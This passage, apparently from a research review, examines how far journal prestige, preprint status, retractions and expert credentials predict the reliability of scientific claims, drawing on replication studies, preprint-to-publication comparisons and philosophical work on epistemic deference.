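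Journals' records also go out of date. Miske and colleagues found that 27.4% of the 62 journals required data sharing in 2018 and 51.6% did by mid-2025. A system that judged a 2026 paper by its journal's performance between 2009 and 2018 could be relying on papers published under rules that the journal has since replaced.

### Impact factors, citations and author standing

Dougherty and Horne tested whether journal impact factors and citation counts in psychology and neighbouring fields predict how accurately authors report their statistics, how strong their evidence is and whether their findings replicate.

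The accuracy data came from a program called statcheck, which reads the statistics in an article and recalculates each p-value, the probability that must be below 5% for a result to count as significant. The data covered 45,144 articles and 667,208 statistical tests. About one article in eight contained an error that changed whether a result was significant, and most of these errors made a result look significant when it wasn't.

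The error rate fell from about 4 per 100 tests in the journals with the lowest impact factors to a little under 2 per 100 in those with the highest. Most of the fall came between impact factors of 0 and 2, and above 2 there was virtually no difference. For this kind of error, then, the impact factor can help to tell obscure journals from established ones, but not to rank the established ones. Articles with at least one such error had slightly more citations on average than articles without (52.1 against 46.8), but once Dougherty and Horne adjusted for the field, the year and other factors, citations and error rates were unrelated.

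To measure strength of evidence, Dougherty and Horne calculated a Bayes factor for each of about 299,000 significant results. A Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio for a real effect against no effect. Starting from even odds, the typical result raised the probability of a real effect to about 90% in a low-ranked journal and about 87% in a high-ranked one. The difference is too small to matter much, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if famous journals demanded stronger evidence. Dougherty and Horne also cite two earlier studies, by Fraley and Vazire in social psychology and by Szucs and Ioannidis in cognitive neuroscience, which found that journals with higher impact factors tended to publish studies with lower statistical power. The correlation was about −0.42.

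The most direct test used 190 attempts to replicate papers from 27 journals, of which 80 (42.1%) succeeded. In the fitted model, doubling a journal's impact factor multiplies the odds of replication by about 0.57 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.84). A finding with a 50% chance of replicating in one journal would have a 36% chance in a journal with twice the impact factor.

This evidence against prestigious journals is weak. The Bayes factor was only 1.5, so the data barely favour a relationship over none. (A Bayes factor penalises a hypothesis that allowed for a wide range of effects in advance, so it can stay near 1 even when the interval excludes zero.) When Dougherty and Horne used the impact factor without the citation and author counts, the Bayes factor slightly favoured no relationship. They also advise caution about the result. The data give only a weak reason to expect fewer replications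 from journals with higher impact factors, and no reason to expect more. Brembs had drawn an even harsher conclusion from other evidence in *Prestigious science journals struggle to reach even average reliability* (2018), which Dougherty and Horne cite.

Citations did no better at predicting replication. Doubling a paper's citations multiplied the odds of replication by about 1.18, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.40, and the Bayes factor was 13 to 1 in favour of no relationship. Most of the interval is above 1, so citations may be slightly informative. But even at the top of the interval, a finding with a 50% chance of replicating would have a 58% chance with twice as many citations.

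An author's standing is harder to judge, because the relevant data cover only 100 of the replications. In that group, neither the first author's citations nor the prestige of their institution predicted success. For institutional prestige, though, the interval is wide enough that each step up the scale could raise or lower the odds of success by roughly 30%, so authors at famous universities could have a modest advantage that 100 studies are too few to detect.

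### How surprising claims can cancel better methods

Studies in prestigious journals might have better methods and still replicate no more often than studies elsewhere, because these journals prefer surprising claims, which are more likely to be false.

Imagine two journals. Researchers who submit to the first, journal C, test 1,000 fairly ordinary hypotheses, half of which are true. Their studies have 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, so they detect 400 of the 500 true effects and get false positives for 25 of the 500 false hypotheses. If C publishes every positive result, 400 of its 425 findings are true, or 94%.

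Journal D is more famous, and its editors prefer surprising results. Its authors also test 1,000 hypotheses, but only 100 are true. Their studies are better, with 95% power, so they detect 95 of the 100 true effects. The false positive rate is still 5%, so they also report positive results for 45 of the 900 false hypotheses. Of Journal D's 140 positive findings, 95 (68%) are true.

More power would hardly help D. Even with perfect power, it would publish 100 true findings and 45 false ones, so only 69% of its findings would be true. To match C, D would have to lower its false positive rate from 5% to about 0.7%, which would cut its false positives from 45 to about 6. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies the starting odds by its likelihood ratio (power ÷ false positive rate), which is 16 for C and 19 for D. D's slightly higher ratio can't make up for its starting odds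 of 1 to 9, compared with 1 to 1 for C.

The real difference in surprise is probably much smaller than in this example. For the 100 replications with the extra data, researchers had rated how surprising each original finding was. Dougherty and Horne found that these ratings rose only weakly with the journal's impact factor. But a small difference is enough to cancel D's advantage in power. The two journals would be equally reliable if 46% of D's hypotheses were true, compared with 50% of C's.

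More surprising findings also seemed to replicate less often in that group, although the Bayes factor was again inconclusive. Readers can often recognize implausible findings like these themselves, and people who forecast the outcomes of SCORE's replications were correct about three-quarters of the time.

Surprise can't fully explain SCORE's replication rate, which was about half. If replications catch 95% of true effects, about 90% of C's findings should replicate and about 65% of D's. Some of SCORE's failed replications may have missed true effects, or tested effects that appear only under the original conditions. But another likely reason for the low rate is that the false positive rate in practice is well above 5%, because researchers can try several analyses and report the one that worked. Tyner and colleagues list such practices among the popular explanations for low replication rates.

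If some journals limit false positives better than others, a journal's name could help predict whether a finding is reliable, even when the overall comparison makes the name look uninformative. Suppose journal D keeps its false positive rate to 5%, while the rate at a less careful journal rises to 20%.

| Journal | Hypotheses tested that are true | Power | False positive rate | Published findings that are true |
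| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful, surprising claims (D) | 10% | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| Careless, ordinary claims | 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Careless, surprising claims | 10% | 80% | 20% | 31% |

A reader with a surprising claim should give it a 68% chance of being true if it appeared in D and only 31% if it appeared in a careless journal, so D's name raises the estimate by 37 percentage points. D's name could seem to count against a paper if D were compared with a careless journal that publishes ordinary claims, because 68% of D's papers are true against 80% of the other journal's. Calibrated source trust depends on the first comparison, because the reader can already see from the content how surprising a claim is.

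The replications that Dougherty and Horne used can't properly test whether equally surprising claims are more reliable in prestigious journals. The 100 studies with surprise ratings come from only three journals, which cover different parts of psychology, so the effect of impact factor can't be separated from that of subject matter. The known differences in methods don't suggest that prestigious journals have a large hidden advantage, since studies in higher-ranked journals had lower statistical power and no stronger evidence. Dougherty and Horne also point out that if prestigious journals publish less likely claims, they should require *more* evidence for them, which they don't seem to do. That is a strong argument against rewarding scientists for where they publish, but it doesn't establish how much less a reader should believe the same surprising claim in a lesser journal.

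### How far these results reach

All of these studies compare fairly respectable journals with each other. SCORE's researchers looked for journals that were "well-regarded", published quantitative research and had enough papers. The 62 they chose include some of the most selective journals in economics and sociology, but none from the bottom of the range. Prestige could therefore matter a great deal across all journals and still explain little about the differences among these. Similarly, height could matter a great deal for basketball in the general population and still explain little about who scores most in a professional league.

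The most important gap in the evidence is predatory journals. A journal that accepts everything doesn't filter out false claims, although honest researchers sometimes send it good work. An AI system could reasonably trust an unknown predatory journal much less than an established one, and the weak results for impact factors are no reason not to. Reporting errors fall between impact factors of 0 and 2, which fits the idea that a journal's name is more useful at the bottom of the range than at the top. Measuring how much less trust predatory journals deserve would require replicating the findings they publish.

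Only eight of the 190 replicated articles that Dougherty and Horne analysed came from journals with an impact factor above 10. When they left those eight out, the negative relationship became stronger, which suggests that the eight did better than the trend would predict, but eight papers are too few to establish that. A claim about journals like Nature and Science also shouldn't rest on a trend line fitted mostly to specialist psychology journals.

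The choice of papers could also bias the results. SCORE's teams replicated the studies they could afford to, and Tyner and colleagues see no way to tell whether more expensive studies would have done better or worse. If famous journals publish more of the large, costly studies, a comparison based on cheap replications will miss part of what those journals do well. SCORE also included only positive claims, so its rates don't apply to papers that report finding no effect. Much of the evidence comes from psychology, which made up 24% of the papers SCORE sampled but 35% of those it replicated. Dougherty and Horne's data come almost entirely from psychology and related fields.

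The impact factor is also a poor measure of prestige. Dougherty and Horne gave every article its journal's 2017 impact factor, including articles from 1985. They did this because committees usually see the latest figure, but a journal's standing can change a lot in thirty years. Researchers also respect some journals more than their citation averages would suggest. Errors like these usually make a real relationship look weaker than it is, so a better measure of reputation might predict replication somewhat better, or might confirm that famous journals do worse.

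The numbers in this section should not be applied directly to medicine. The median original study in SCORE had a sample of 206, while the RECOVERY trial of dexamethasone had 6,425 patients. Researchers usually register the main outcome of a large trial in advance, which leaves them less room to choose a flattering analysis. The laboratory work that comes before such trials may be more like psychology, and Tyner and colleagues note that replications in preclinical cancer biology gave results similar to those in the social sciences. A medical journal's name might therefore deserve different weight for a drug trial than for an experiment on mice.

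In particle physics, researchers usually announce a discovery only if chance alone would produce such a strong signal about once in 3.5 million tries. At that threshold, even a very surprising claim is unlikely to be a statistical fluke, so the calculation for journals C and D hardly applies. The main danger is a fault in the equipment or analysis, and a journal's record would matter only if its referees were good at finding such faults. Mathematical proofs don't depend on samples. A journal's name could indicate how often its referees miss gaps in proofs, but replications of psychology experiments don't measure that.

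## What peer review adds to a preprint

Peer review could make journal articles more reliable than preprints in two ways. Reviewers can get authors to fix a paper, and editors can reject a bad one. Researchers measure the fixes by comparing preprints with their journal versions, and they have found that conclusions rarely change. These comparisons leave out every preprint that never reached a journal, including any that editors rejected for good reason, and researchers know far less about those. So the comparisons can't establish that preprints in general are about as reliable as journal articles, though people often cite them as evidence of this.

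### How much a paper changes on the way to a journal

The largest comparison covers bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology. In *Tracking claim changes from preprint to publication across 72,644 biomedical studies* (2026), Ruslan Rust and colleagues matched preprints with their journal versions. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the main claim in each pair of abstracts and judged how much it had changed. The claim stayed the same in 39.8% of pairs, changed slightly in 50.0% and changed substantially in 10.2%. Papers that took longer to reach a journal tended to change more.

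Four people labelled 550 of the pairs as a check, and the model agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. But a reviewer on PREreview, a site where researchers post reviews of preprints, worried that the model would tend to choose a main claim that appears in both abstracts, because it apparently read both before choosing. The analysis might therefore have missed claims that were dropped entirely, so the true share of substantial changes could be above 10.2%.

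Rust and colleagues also reported that claims became more cautious twice as often as they became more confident (8.4% against 4.2%). That result is less reliable. Another reviewer on PREreview pointed out that, among the pairs where most of the human raters agreed, the raters found a shift in confidence in 11.1%, while the model labeled 25.5% as shifted.

In *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) compared full preprints with their journal versions. They followed 152 preprints from 2021, of which 119 had been published in a journal by October 2022. In 65 of the 119, the two versions differed in the outcomes, analysis, results or conclusion. The result for the main outcome changed in 33, but usually by very little. Where those trials reported an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome with and without the treatment,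 the journal's figure was typically 1.01 times the preprint's.

Only two of the 119 trials changed their conclusion about whether the treatment worked. In one, the authors withdrew the preprint because of errors in their analysis, and the journal version no longer reported a benefit. In the other, the preprint showed no clear benefit, but the journal version did after the authors changed their statistical method. The first change clearly corrected an error, but the second is harder to interpret because switching analyses can also produce a false positive.

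*Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* (Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues, 2024) compared the preprint and journal versions of 109 trials of COVID-19 drugs. In 81 trials, every outcome matched. Nine had small changes in an estimated effect and one effect changed direction, but no trial's overall conclusion changed. The study left out 13 trials whose preprints gave only interim results, so a reader with an interim preprint should expect larger changes.

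Estimates about the epidemic itself were also fairly stable. Nelson, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of evidence reported in preprints during peer review*, tracked 1,606 estimates from 100 preprints, such as death rates and the number of people each patient infects. About 11% of the estimates were missing from the journal versions. The rest changed by 6% on average, with no tendency to rise or fall, and their margins of error shrank by about 7%. The paper also reports a correlation above 0.99 between the old and new values, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The values range from around a millionth to around a million, so even doubling an estimate would barely affect the correlation.

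Two other studies found more change. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020) found that the abstract's conclusion changed in about a quarter of studies, including some that had only been revised as preprints. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) found that conclusions changed more than twice as often in COVID-19 abstracts as in others. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted as a change.

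| Study | Papers compared | What counted as a change | Share changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oikonomidi and colleagues | 139 studies of COVID-19 interventions | The abstract's conclusion | 24% |
| Brierley and colleagues | COVID-19 papers | The abstract's conclusion | 17.2% |
| Brierley and colleagues | Other papers | The abstract's conclusion | 7.2% |
| Rust and colleagues | 72,644 biology papers | Substantial change to the main claim | 10.2% |
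| Bai and colleagues | 119 COVID-19 trials | Whether the treatment had a notable benefit | 1.7% |
| Davidson and colleagues | 109 COVID-19 drug trials | The overall conclusion | 0% |

The pattern also holds over a longer period. In *Differences Between Manuscript Versions*, Malički, Jerončić and colleagues pooled 67 studies published since 1978, 31 of which compared preprints with journal articles. Titles, author lists, conflict-of-interest statements and numerical results changed most often, and conclusions least often. Most of the studies covered health research, so the review provides little evidence about other subjects.

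More prestigious journals may ask for more changes. Among the 119 trials Bai and colleagues studied, 69% of the 49 in journals with an impact factor of 50 or more had changed in some substantial way, compared with 44% of the other 70. The largest difference was in which subgroups of patients the authors analysed. Yet the conclusion did not change in any of the 49.

These figures give a rough upper limit on how much revision can help. If the main claim changes in 10% of papers, revision can raise the share of correct claims by at most 10 percentage points, and only if every changed claim went from wrong to right. For COVID-19 trials, the maximum is about 2 points. Peer review isn't responsible for all of the improvement either, since authors also revise papers on their own and in response to people who read the preprint.

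But a claim can also survive review because nobody noticed it was wrong. About half of the journal papers in SCORE failed to replicate, so in the social sciences many unreliable claims must pass through review largely unchanged. The comparisons therefore support trusting a preprint on its way to a journal nearly as much as the article it will become, but they don't show how much to trust that article.

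### Preprints that never reach a journal

A reader usually can't know whether a new preprint will later appear in a journal. According to the review *The academic impact of Open Science*, about two-thirds of bioRxiv preprints eventually appeared in journals, typically after five and a half months. The share varies widely by subject. *A bibliometric analysis of preprints in traditional, complementary, and integrative medicine research* found that 612 of 1,980 preprints, or 31%, had done so.

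Suppose a server holds 400 preprints, half of them strong studies and half weak. As in the earlier example, strong studies replicate 75% of the time and weak ones 30%. Journals accept 160 of the 200 strong studies and 80 of the 200 weak ones. Of the 240 accepted, 144 replicate (120 strong and 24 weak), or 60%. Of the other 160, 66 replicate (30 strong and 36 weak), or 41%.

Someone who finds one of these preprints on the day it appears can't tell which group it will join, so the right figure is the average for the whole server, 52.5%, which is 7.5 points below the figure for a journal article. If the preprint is still unpublished three years later, the right figure is close to 41%, about 19 points below the journal figure. An AI system that treats all preprints alike will therefore trust new ones too little or old unpublished ones too much. It could avoid this by checking the date.

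The example assumes that journals can tell strong studies from weak ones, and the evidence for this is mixed. Bai and colleagues rated each trial's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its design or conduct had distorted the result. At any given time after posting, low-risk trials were about three times as likely as high-risk ones to be published next in a journal. Trials with more than 1,000 patients were about twice as likely as those with 200 or fewer. Whether the treatment had worked made little difference, which is reassuring because a preference for positive results would select papers for something other than their quality.

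Nelson and colleagues studied 67 COVID-19 preprints that outside experts had scored for quality, and found that the scores did not predict which ones reached a journal. Davidson and colleagues saw few differences between published trials and trials that stayed preprints. *An evaluation of the preprints*, a study of research on the 2022 mpox outbreak, found no pattern that separated the two groups, and the papers in both were mostly of low quality.

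Bai and colleagues' result deserves more weight for trials because they had more papers than Nelson and colleagues and used a standard tool designed for trials. But a trial's size and most of its sources of bias are visible in the preprint itself. A system that has judged these well should lower its confidence only a little further if no journal has accepted the trial.

### When researchers repeated claims from preprints

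The most direct evidence on whether preprint findings are reliable comes from a project within SCORE, reported in Marcoci and colleagues' *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025). They selected 100 claims about human behaviour from preprints that appeared in the first months of the pandemic, and teams tried to replicate 35 of them. Six replications had too little statistical power to count. Of the other 29, 19 succeeded (about 66%), including 11 of the 16 that collected new data and 8 of the 13 that used existing data from another source.

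Twenty-nine claims are too few to show that preprints are more reliable than journal articles. The long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 80%, and that range includes SCORE's replication rate of about half for journal papers.

The claims also differ from those in SCORE's journal sample in ways that affect how easily they replicate. Marcoci and colleagues wanted claims that somebody could retest by November 2020, and researchers then chose which ones to attempt. Many were simple survey findings about attitudes to the pandemic, and some effects were large. One preprint reported a correlation of 0.61, and the replication produced 0.51. The median in SCORE's original journal studies was 0.25, and weak effects are more likely to be flukes.

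Some of the replications that used existing data also covered mostly the same places as the original studies. One original study covered 3,037 counties and its replication covered 3,076, so most of the counties must have been the same. If something unusual about those counties produced the first result, it could easily have produced the second. On the other hand, behaviour changed quickly during the pandemic, so a finding that was true in April 2020 could fail a fair test a few months later.

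Some of these claims have since appeared in journals, so the project didn't test papers that journals had rejected. Marcoci and colleagues chose their sample to test forecasters, and they warn against reading the results as a verdict on the quality of social science about the pandemic. The replications do rule out a very low opinion of claims like these. A system that gave each claim a 20% chance of holding up because no journal had reviewed it would have been badly wrong.

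A fair test would replicate preprints on similar topics, with similar methods and from the same year, including some that reached journals and some that never did. Finding the papers would be easier than funding the replications, because *PreprintToPaper dataset* (Badalova, Sienkiewicz and Mayr, 2026) already provides records for 145,517 bioRxiv preprints, connected to journal articles.

### Retractions

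Rust and colleagues also found that papers with a preprint were retracted less often than papers without one. Authors who post their work early may be more careful, or readers may catch mistakes before the journal version appears. But authors choose whether to post, and those who do may differ from those who don't in field, funding and the journals they write for. The reviewer on PREreview who questioned how the model chose claims also couldn't tell how Rust and colleagues had picked the papers without preprints. If those papers were older, for instance, people would have had longer to find problems in them.

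Retraction rates are a poor measure of error in any case, because they depend on three things:

retraction rate = share of papers with a serious problem × chance that someone finds it × chance that the journal then retracts

Suppose 2% of the papers in an obscure journal have serious problems, but hardly anyone reads the journal, so only 5% of those papers are retracted. Its retraction rate is 0.1%. In a famous journal, 1% of papers have serious problems, but readers and editors get 40% of those retracted, so its rate is 0.4%. The famous journal's retraction rate is four times as high, even though its share of bad papers is half as large.

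Trends over time have the same weakness. The Scientist's *Rising retraction rates* shows a spike in 2023, when journals retracted almost 8,000 papers in health and basic life science. Retractions are counted in the year journals issue them, so the spike doesn't mean that papers written in 2023 were unusually bad.

Comparing preprints with journal articles this way is harder still, because a preprint may never get a formal retraction notice. Authors sometimes withdraw preprints, as they did with two of the 152 trials that Bai and colleagues followed, but many flawed ones probably stay online. The lack of a retraction is therefore weaker evidence in favour of a preprint than of a well-read journal article. A retraction notice is still very informative about a single paper, so a system should check for one whatever the venue. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions, now lists more than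 65,000.

### AI-written papers and paper mills

Most of the comparisons above use papers written before language models were common, and the models have since changed what preprint servers and journals receive. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examines over 15 million abstracts for words that suddenly became more frequent after language models appeared. It estimates that authors used a model on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024, and on as many as 40% in some groups of papers.

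Many scientists use language models to improve their English, which is different from faking a study. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) searched titles and abstracts for 12 words that models favour. In 2024, 15.8% of retracted papers had at least one of them, against 8.1% of published papers. But retraction is so rare that, by Bayes' rule, the chance that a paper is one of the retracted ones rises only from about 1 in 2,000 for papers without these words to about 1 in 940 for papers with them. A system that marked down every paper that sounded AI-written would be wrong about nearly all of them. The study's authors warn against reading the difference as cause and effect.

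A clear, well-organised manuscript used to be a sign that somebody had put time into it. Language models have made that sign less useful, because almost anyone can now produce such a manuscript in minutes, whether or not there is a real study behind it.

Paper mills are businesses that produce fake or worthless papers and sell places on the author list. Their customers usually want a journal publication for their CV, so mills have little reason to post preprints. That could be one reason papers without preprints have more retractions. The researcher Jennifer Byrne told The Scientist that scientists can waste time and money trying to build on experiments that never took place.

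Papers based on real data can also deserve little trust. Many journals make authors sign a statement that they had full access to the data and take responsibility for it. A guest post, Retraction Watch's *The uncomfortable truth an explosion of papers reveals* (2026), questions whether the researchers behind a recent surge of papers had that access. Retraction Watch also lists more than 450 hijacked journals, whose names and websites fraudsters have copied.

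Preprint servers have a problem with volume. *36 Preprints Withdrawn* (Bik, 2026) describes an independent scholar who uploaded 107 items to the networking site ResearchGate in four months. Many of the scholar's manuscripts criticised people who investigate suspect papers, including Bik. By late November 2026, all 36 of the scholar's papers on the preprint server SSRN were labelled "withdrawn", but the ResearchGate profile still listed 143 items. A search tool that found a copy elsewhere might not retrieve SSRN's label.

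Some servers have responded by tightening their rules. In October 2025 arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, began requiring review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review at a journal or conference before authors post them. A new computer science review article on arXiv may therefore have passed peer review even though it looks like any other preprint. A year later, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed a cap on preprints at arXiv alongside OpenAI's mass release of mathematics papers.

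*Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) documents a rise in journal citations to preprints that were never formally published. Reviewers of the citing article may not have checked those preprints, so an AI system that traces a claim in a respected journal back to its source can end up at unreviewed work.

Cutts (2026) reports in *What drives hyped science coverage?* that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has proposed requiring scientists it funds to post a draft when they submit a paper to a journal, as the Gates Foundation already does. Preprints would then include work that its authors would rather have kept private until after review. The average preprint might get worse or better, so anyone using today's figures for preprints would have to measure them again.

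## When deferring to credentials is justified

An AI system should sometimes give the experts' answer even when its own reading of the evidence points the other way. Similarly, someone who has spent an evening reading about their illness and disagrees with the specialist should usually take the specialist's advice. Philosophers have explained why, but mostly for a person who knows little about the subject and has no time to learn. A language model can read thousands of papers on a question, so the explanation only partly applies. How far it applies depends largely on how easily a well-written bad argument can mislead the model.

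### The argument for deference

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things a philosopher believes without the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that a stalling car needs its carburetor rebuilt. Anyone could work out how to get the evidence for one such belief, but nobody lives long enough to get it for all of them. Hardwig concludes that people can have good reasons to believe a claim without having the evidence, provided they have good reasons to think somebody else has it.

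Applied to credentials, the argument goes like this:

1. Experts are more likely than the person asking to be right about a question in their field.
2. Credentials show who the experts are.
3. The person asking can't assess the evidence better than the experts can.
4. So the person asking should adopt the experts' view.

Hardwig went as far as to argue that patients should not diagnose themselves, even after reading up on the problem. He accepted that a layperson may raise objections, and that one may even be devastating, but held that only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is. If the expert dismisses the objection, the layperson may have to accept that it is a bad one even though it still seems good.

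A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is protecting colleagues. Hardwig thought that if the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgment or admit to having no rational basis for choosing a side.

### Do experts know better than the AI?

When Hardwig wrote, the person asking nearly always knew less than the expert. Whether an AI system knows less depends on the question. A computer checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026, so nobody had to defer to a mathematician about whether its logic was right.

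Most experimental science is different, as one of Hardwig's examples shows. A physics paper with 99 authors reported a measurement of charmed particles, which decay almost as soon as an accelerator produces them. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to find 47 that counted. The article was three and a half pages long, and many of its authors would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in it.

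An AI system that has read the paper and everything it cites still hasn't seen the pictures. If the system suspects that some of the 47 events were misidentified, the team is much more likely to be right. The team had no such advantage in judging what the result meant for theory. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that all 99 were experimentalists and that none could have made the theoretical revisions the result might require. A system that knows the theoretical literature well might do better than any of them. The authors' standing as physicists is the same for both questions, so the system can't use it to decide when to defer.

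Experts may also be less reliable than their standing suggests. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and cites evidence that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' judgments, or even than chance. That is a good reason to be wary of an expert's forecast about something nobody can yet measure, but a weaker reason to doubt what experts say about settled matters. Someone who knows more can be right far more often than someone else with the same biases.

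### How to tell who the experts are

Hardwig said little about how a layperson should choose between experts. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) identifies five kinds of evidence a novice can use when two apparent experts disagree: the arguments each side gives, the number of other experts who agree with each side, other experts' appraisals of the two, the two experts' interests and biases, and their past records.

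Credentials are a form of appraisal. A degree or professional licence means that established people in the field judged that the holder had learned its methods and basic facts, so it is only as reliable as their judgment. A school of astrology could set difficult exams, and its graduates would still be no better at predicting the future. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who doubted that mental health professionals had real expertise, despite their many credentials.

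Publication in a journal is an even less direct credential. A medical degree is evidence of a person's competence, but acceptance by a journal shows only that editors thought a paper worth printing, perhaps on the advice of reviewers who were not sure its conclusion was true. It is often unclear whose view a system would adopt by deferring to a journal. The Lancet, for example, had no single view to adopt on steroids for COVID-19, because it printed both sides of the argument. A system can use a journal's acceptance as evidence about a paper, but any deference would be to the authors.

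Counting how many experts agree is risky for a reason that Goldman proves with Bayes' rule. Suppose Xavier and Yolanda both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is

[P(Xavier believes it | true) ÷ P(Xavier believes it | false)] × [P(Yolanda believes it | Xavier does, true) ÷ P(Yolanda believes it | Xavier does, false)]

If Yolanda believes whatever Xavier believes, she will agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so her agreement adds nothing. A guru with a million such followers is no more credible than a guru with none. The same is true if she agrees with Xavier 80% of the time, whether he is right or wrong. Her agreement counts only if she is more likely to agree with him when he is right. If she agrees 90% of the time when he is right and 45% when he is wrong, her agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true.

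An AI system can use this result better than most people. Forty review articles that say a treatment works may all rely on one trial. A patient wouldn't have time to find that out, but a system that can follow the citations would see it. Goldman notes that people in the same field very often share an influence, so a novice shouldn't assume that they reached their views independently.

Interests are also fairly easy to look up, since many papers include a funding statement that a system can read however famous the journal is. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may come from companies choosing to study the drugs that look most promising. Even so, a favorable conclusion is weaker evidence if the sponsor almost never gets an unfavorable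 one.

Goldman thinks experts' past records may be the best evidence. Novices can use these records even if they lack the expertise to check an answer when it is given, because some claims are hard to assess at first and easy later. Hardly anyone today can say whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Similarly, a driver who can't diagnose an engine can tell whether the car runs after the repair. If some people are repeatedly proved right, it is also reasonable to trust the people they trained.

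A good track record is better evidence than a credential because it measures how often someone has been right, which a credential only suggests. A juror couldn't compile the records of two expert witnesses during a trial, but an AI system could, in principle, check thousands of authors' old claims against later studies. However, few claims have been properly tested. SCORE replicated about three papers per journal, and most authors will have had none replicated. For a new author in a small field, a credential may be the only evidence a system can get about the source.

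### Can the AI judge the evidence for itself?

Hardwig's layperson has not done the research, couldn't do it, can't assess the expert's evidence and may not even understand it. If the research requires a laboratory or patients, a language model hasn't done it and couldn't do it either, but the model usually has far less trouble than the layperson understanding the expert's paper. It is much harder to say whether the model can assess the evidence as well as the expert, and the answer probably varies a great deal by field.

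American courts have struggled with the same question about judges and jurors. According to Goldman, under the governing test from 1923 to 1993, courts admitted scientific testimony only if its basis had gained "general acceptance" in its field. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court then told judges to consider several criteria, including peer review and publication. Cheng (2022) argues in *The Consensus Rule* that *Daubert* requires judges and jurors to settle questions that only experts are competent to settle, and that courts should scrap it. Cheng would have courts ask instead how laypeople can make intelligent decisions about expert topics. An AI model has read more than a juror has, but it may still miss a flaw in a statistical argument.

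Goldman describes how novices can use arguments they can't assess by watching how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never rebuts any in return, the first probably knows more. Goldman also gives a little weight to quick, smooth replies, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are.

Language models have made this method much less useful. Anyone can now use one to write fluent answers to fifty objections in an afternoon, while the doctors who ran a trial may never reply to a critic they consider a crank. A system that counted unanswered objections would favor the crank. To do better, it has to judge whether the answers are good, and a reader who is bad at judging them may not realize it.

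In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, Grundmann argues that the ideal of unrestricted critical thinking for oneself is flawed, and that this helps explain conspiracy thinking and distrust of experts. People who "do their own research" on vaccines often read a great deal, and some end up with worse beliefs than if they had asked a doctor. A model that accepts whatever arguments seem convincing could also end up with worse beliefs, and would then repeat them to everyone who asked.

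### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Even when an AI system has correctly identified experts who are more reliable than it is on some question, philosophers disagree about what it means to adopt their view. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, defends the *pre-emption thesis*, which says that an authority's belief replaces a person's other reasons on the matter instead of adding to them. The person still has those reasons but no longer uses them, just as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it doesn't weigh the law against being late. Zagzebski applies the thesis to machines too, and counts a GPS navigation system as a possible authority.

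Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that an expert's word is always one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest, though sometimes a very strong one. On this view, experts should be advisers, like the expert witnesses both sides call at a trial, whose testimony jurors consider along with everything else they have heard.

The main argument for replacement comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. If an authority makes fewer mistakes than you do, then whenever you overrule it, you go back to your own higher error rate. As Lackey recounts, Zagzebski adds an experiment in which rats did better than people. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. People tend to guess green 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time.

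To see how much of this applies to an AI system, suppose experts answer about 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the system answers about 70% correctly from its own reading, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Share of questions | Chance that the experts are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System and experts agree | 66% | 95% |
| System and experts disagree | 34% | 79% |

Raz is right that the system should always give the experts' answer, because its own has only a 21% chance of being right when the two differ. But the system should be more confident when its own reading agrees with the experts than when it doesn't. If it set that reading aside, it would have to say 90% every time, which is too low for two-thirds of the questions and too high for the rest. To calibrate its trust in a source, the system has to take into account everything it can see, so here it must weigh its own reading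 alongside the experts' answer.

Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, describes a similar argument by the philosopher Katherine Dormandy that an authority's belief together with an independent reason supports a claim better than the belief alone. A language model's reasons may not be independent. Models learned from what experts wrote, so a model and the experts may agree because they share a mistake, in which case the figure of 95% would be too high. If the system found its reason in the expert's own paper, adding that reason to the expert's belief would count it twice. This fits the conclusion of another of Lackey's papers, *To Preempt or Not to Preempt*, that as a general policy we should neither always add an authority's reasons to our own nor always replace our own with them.

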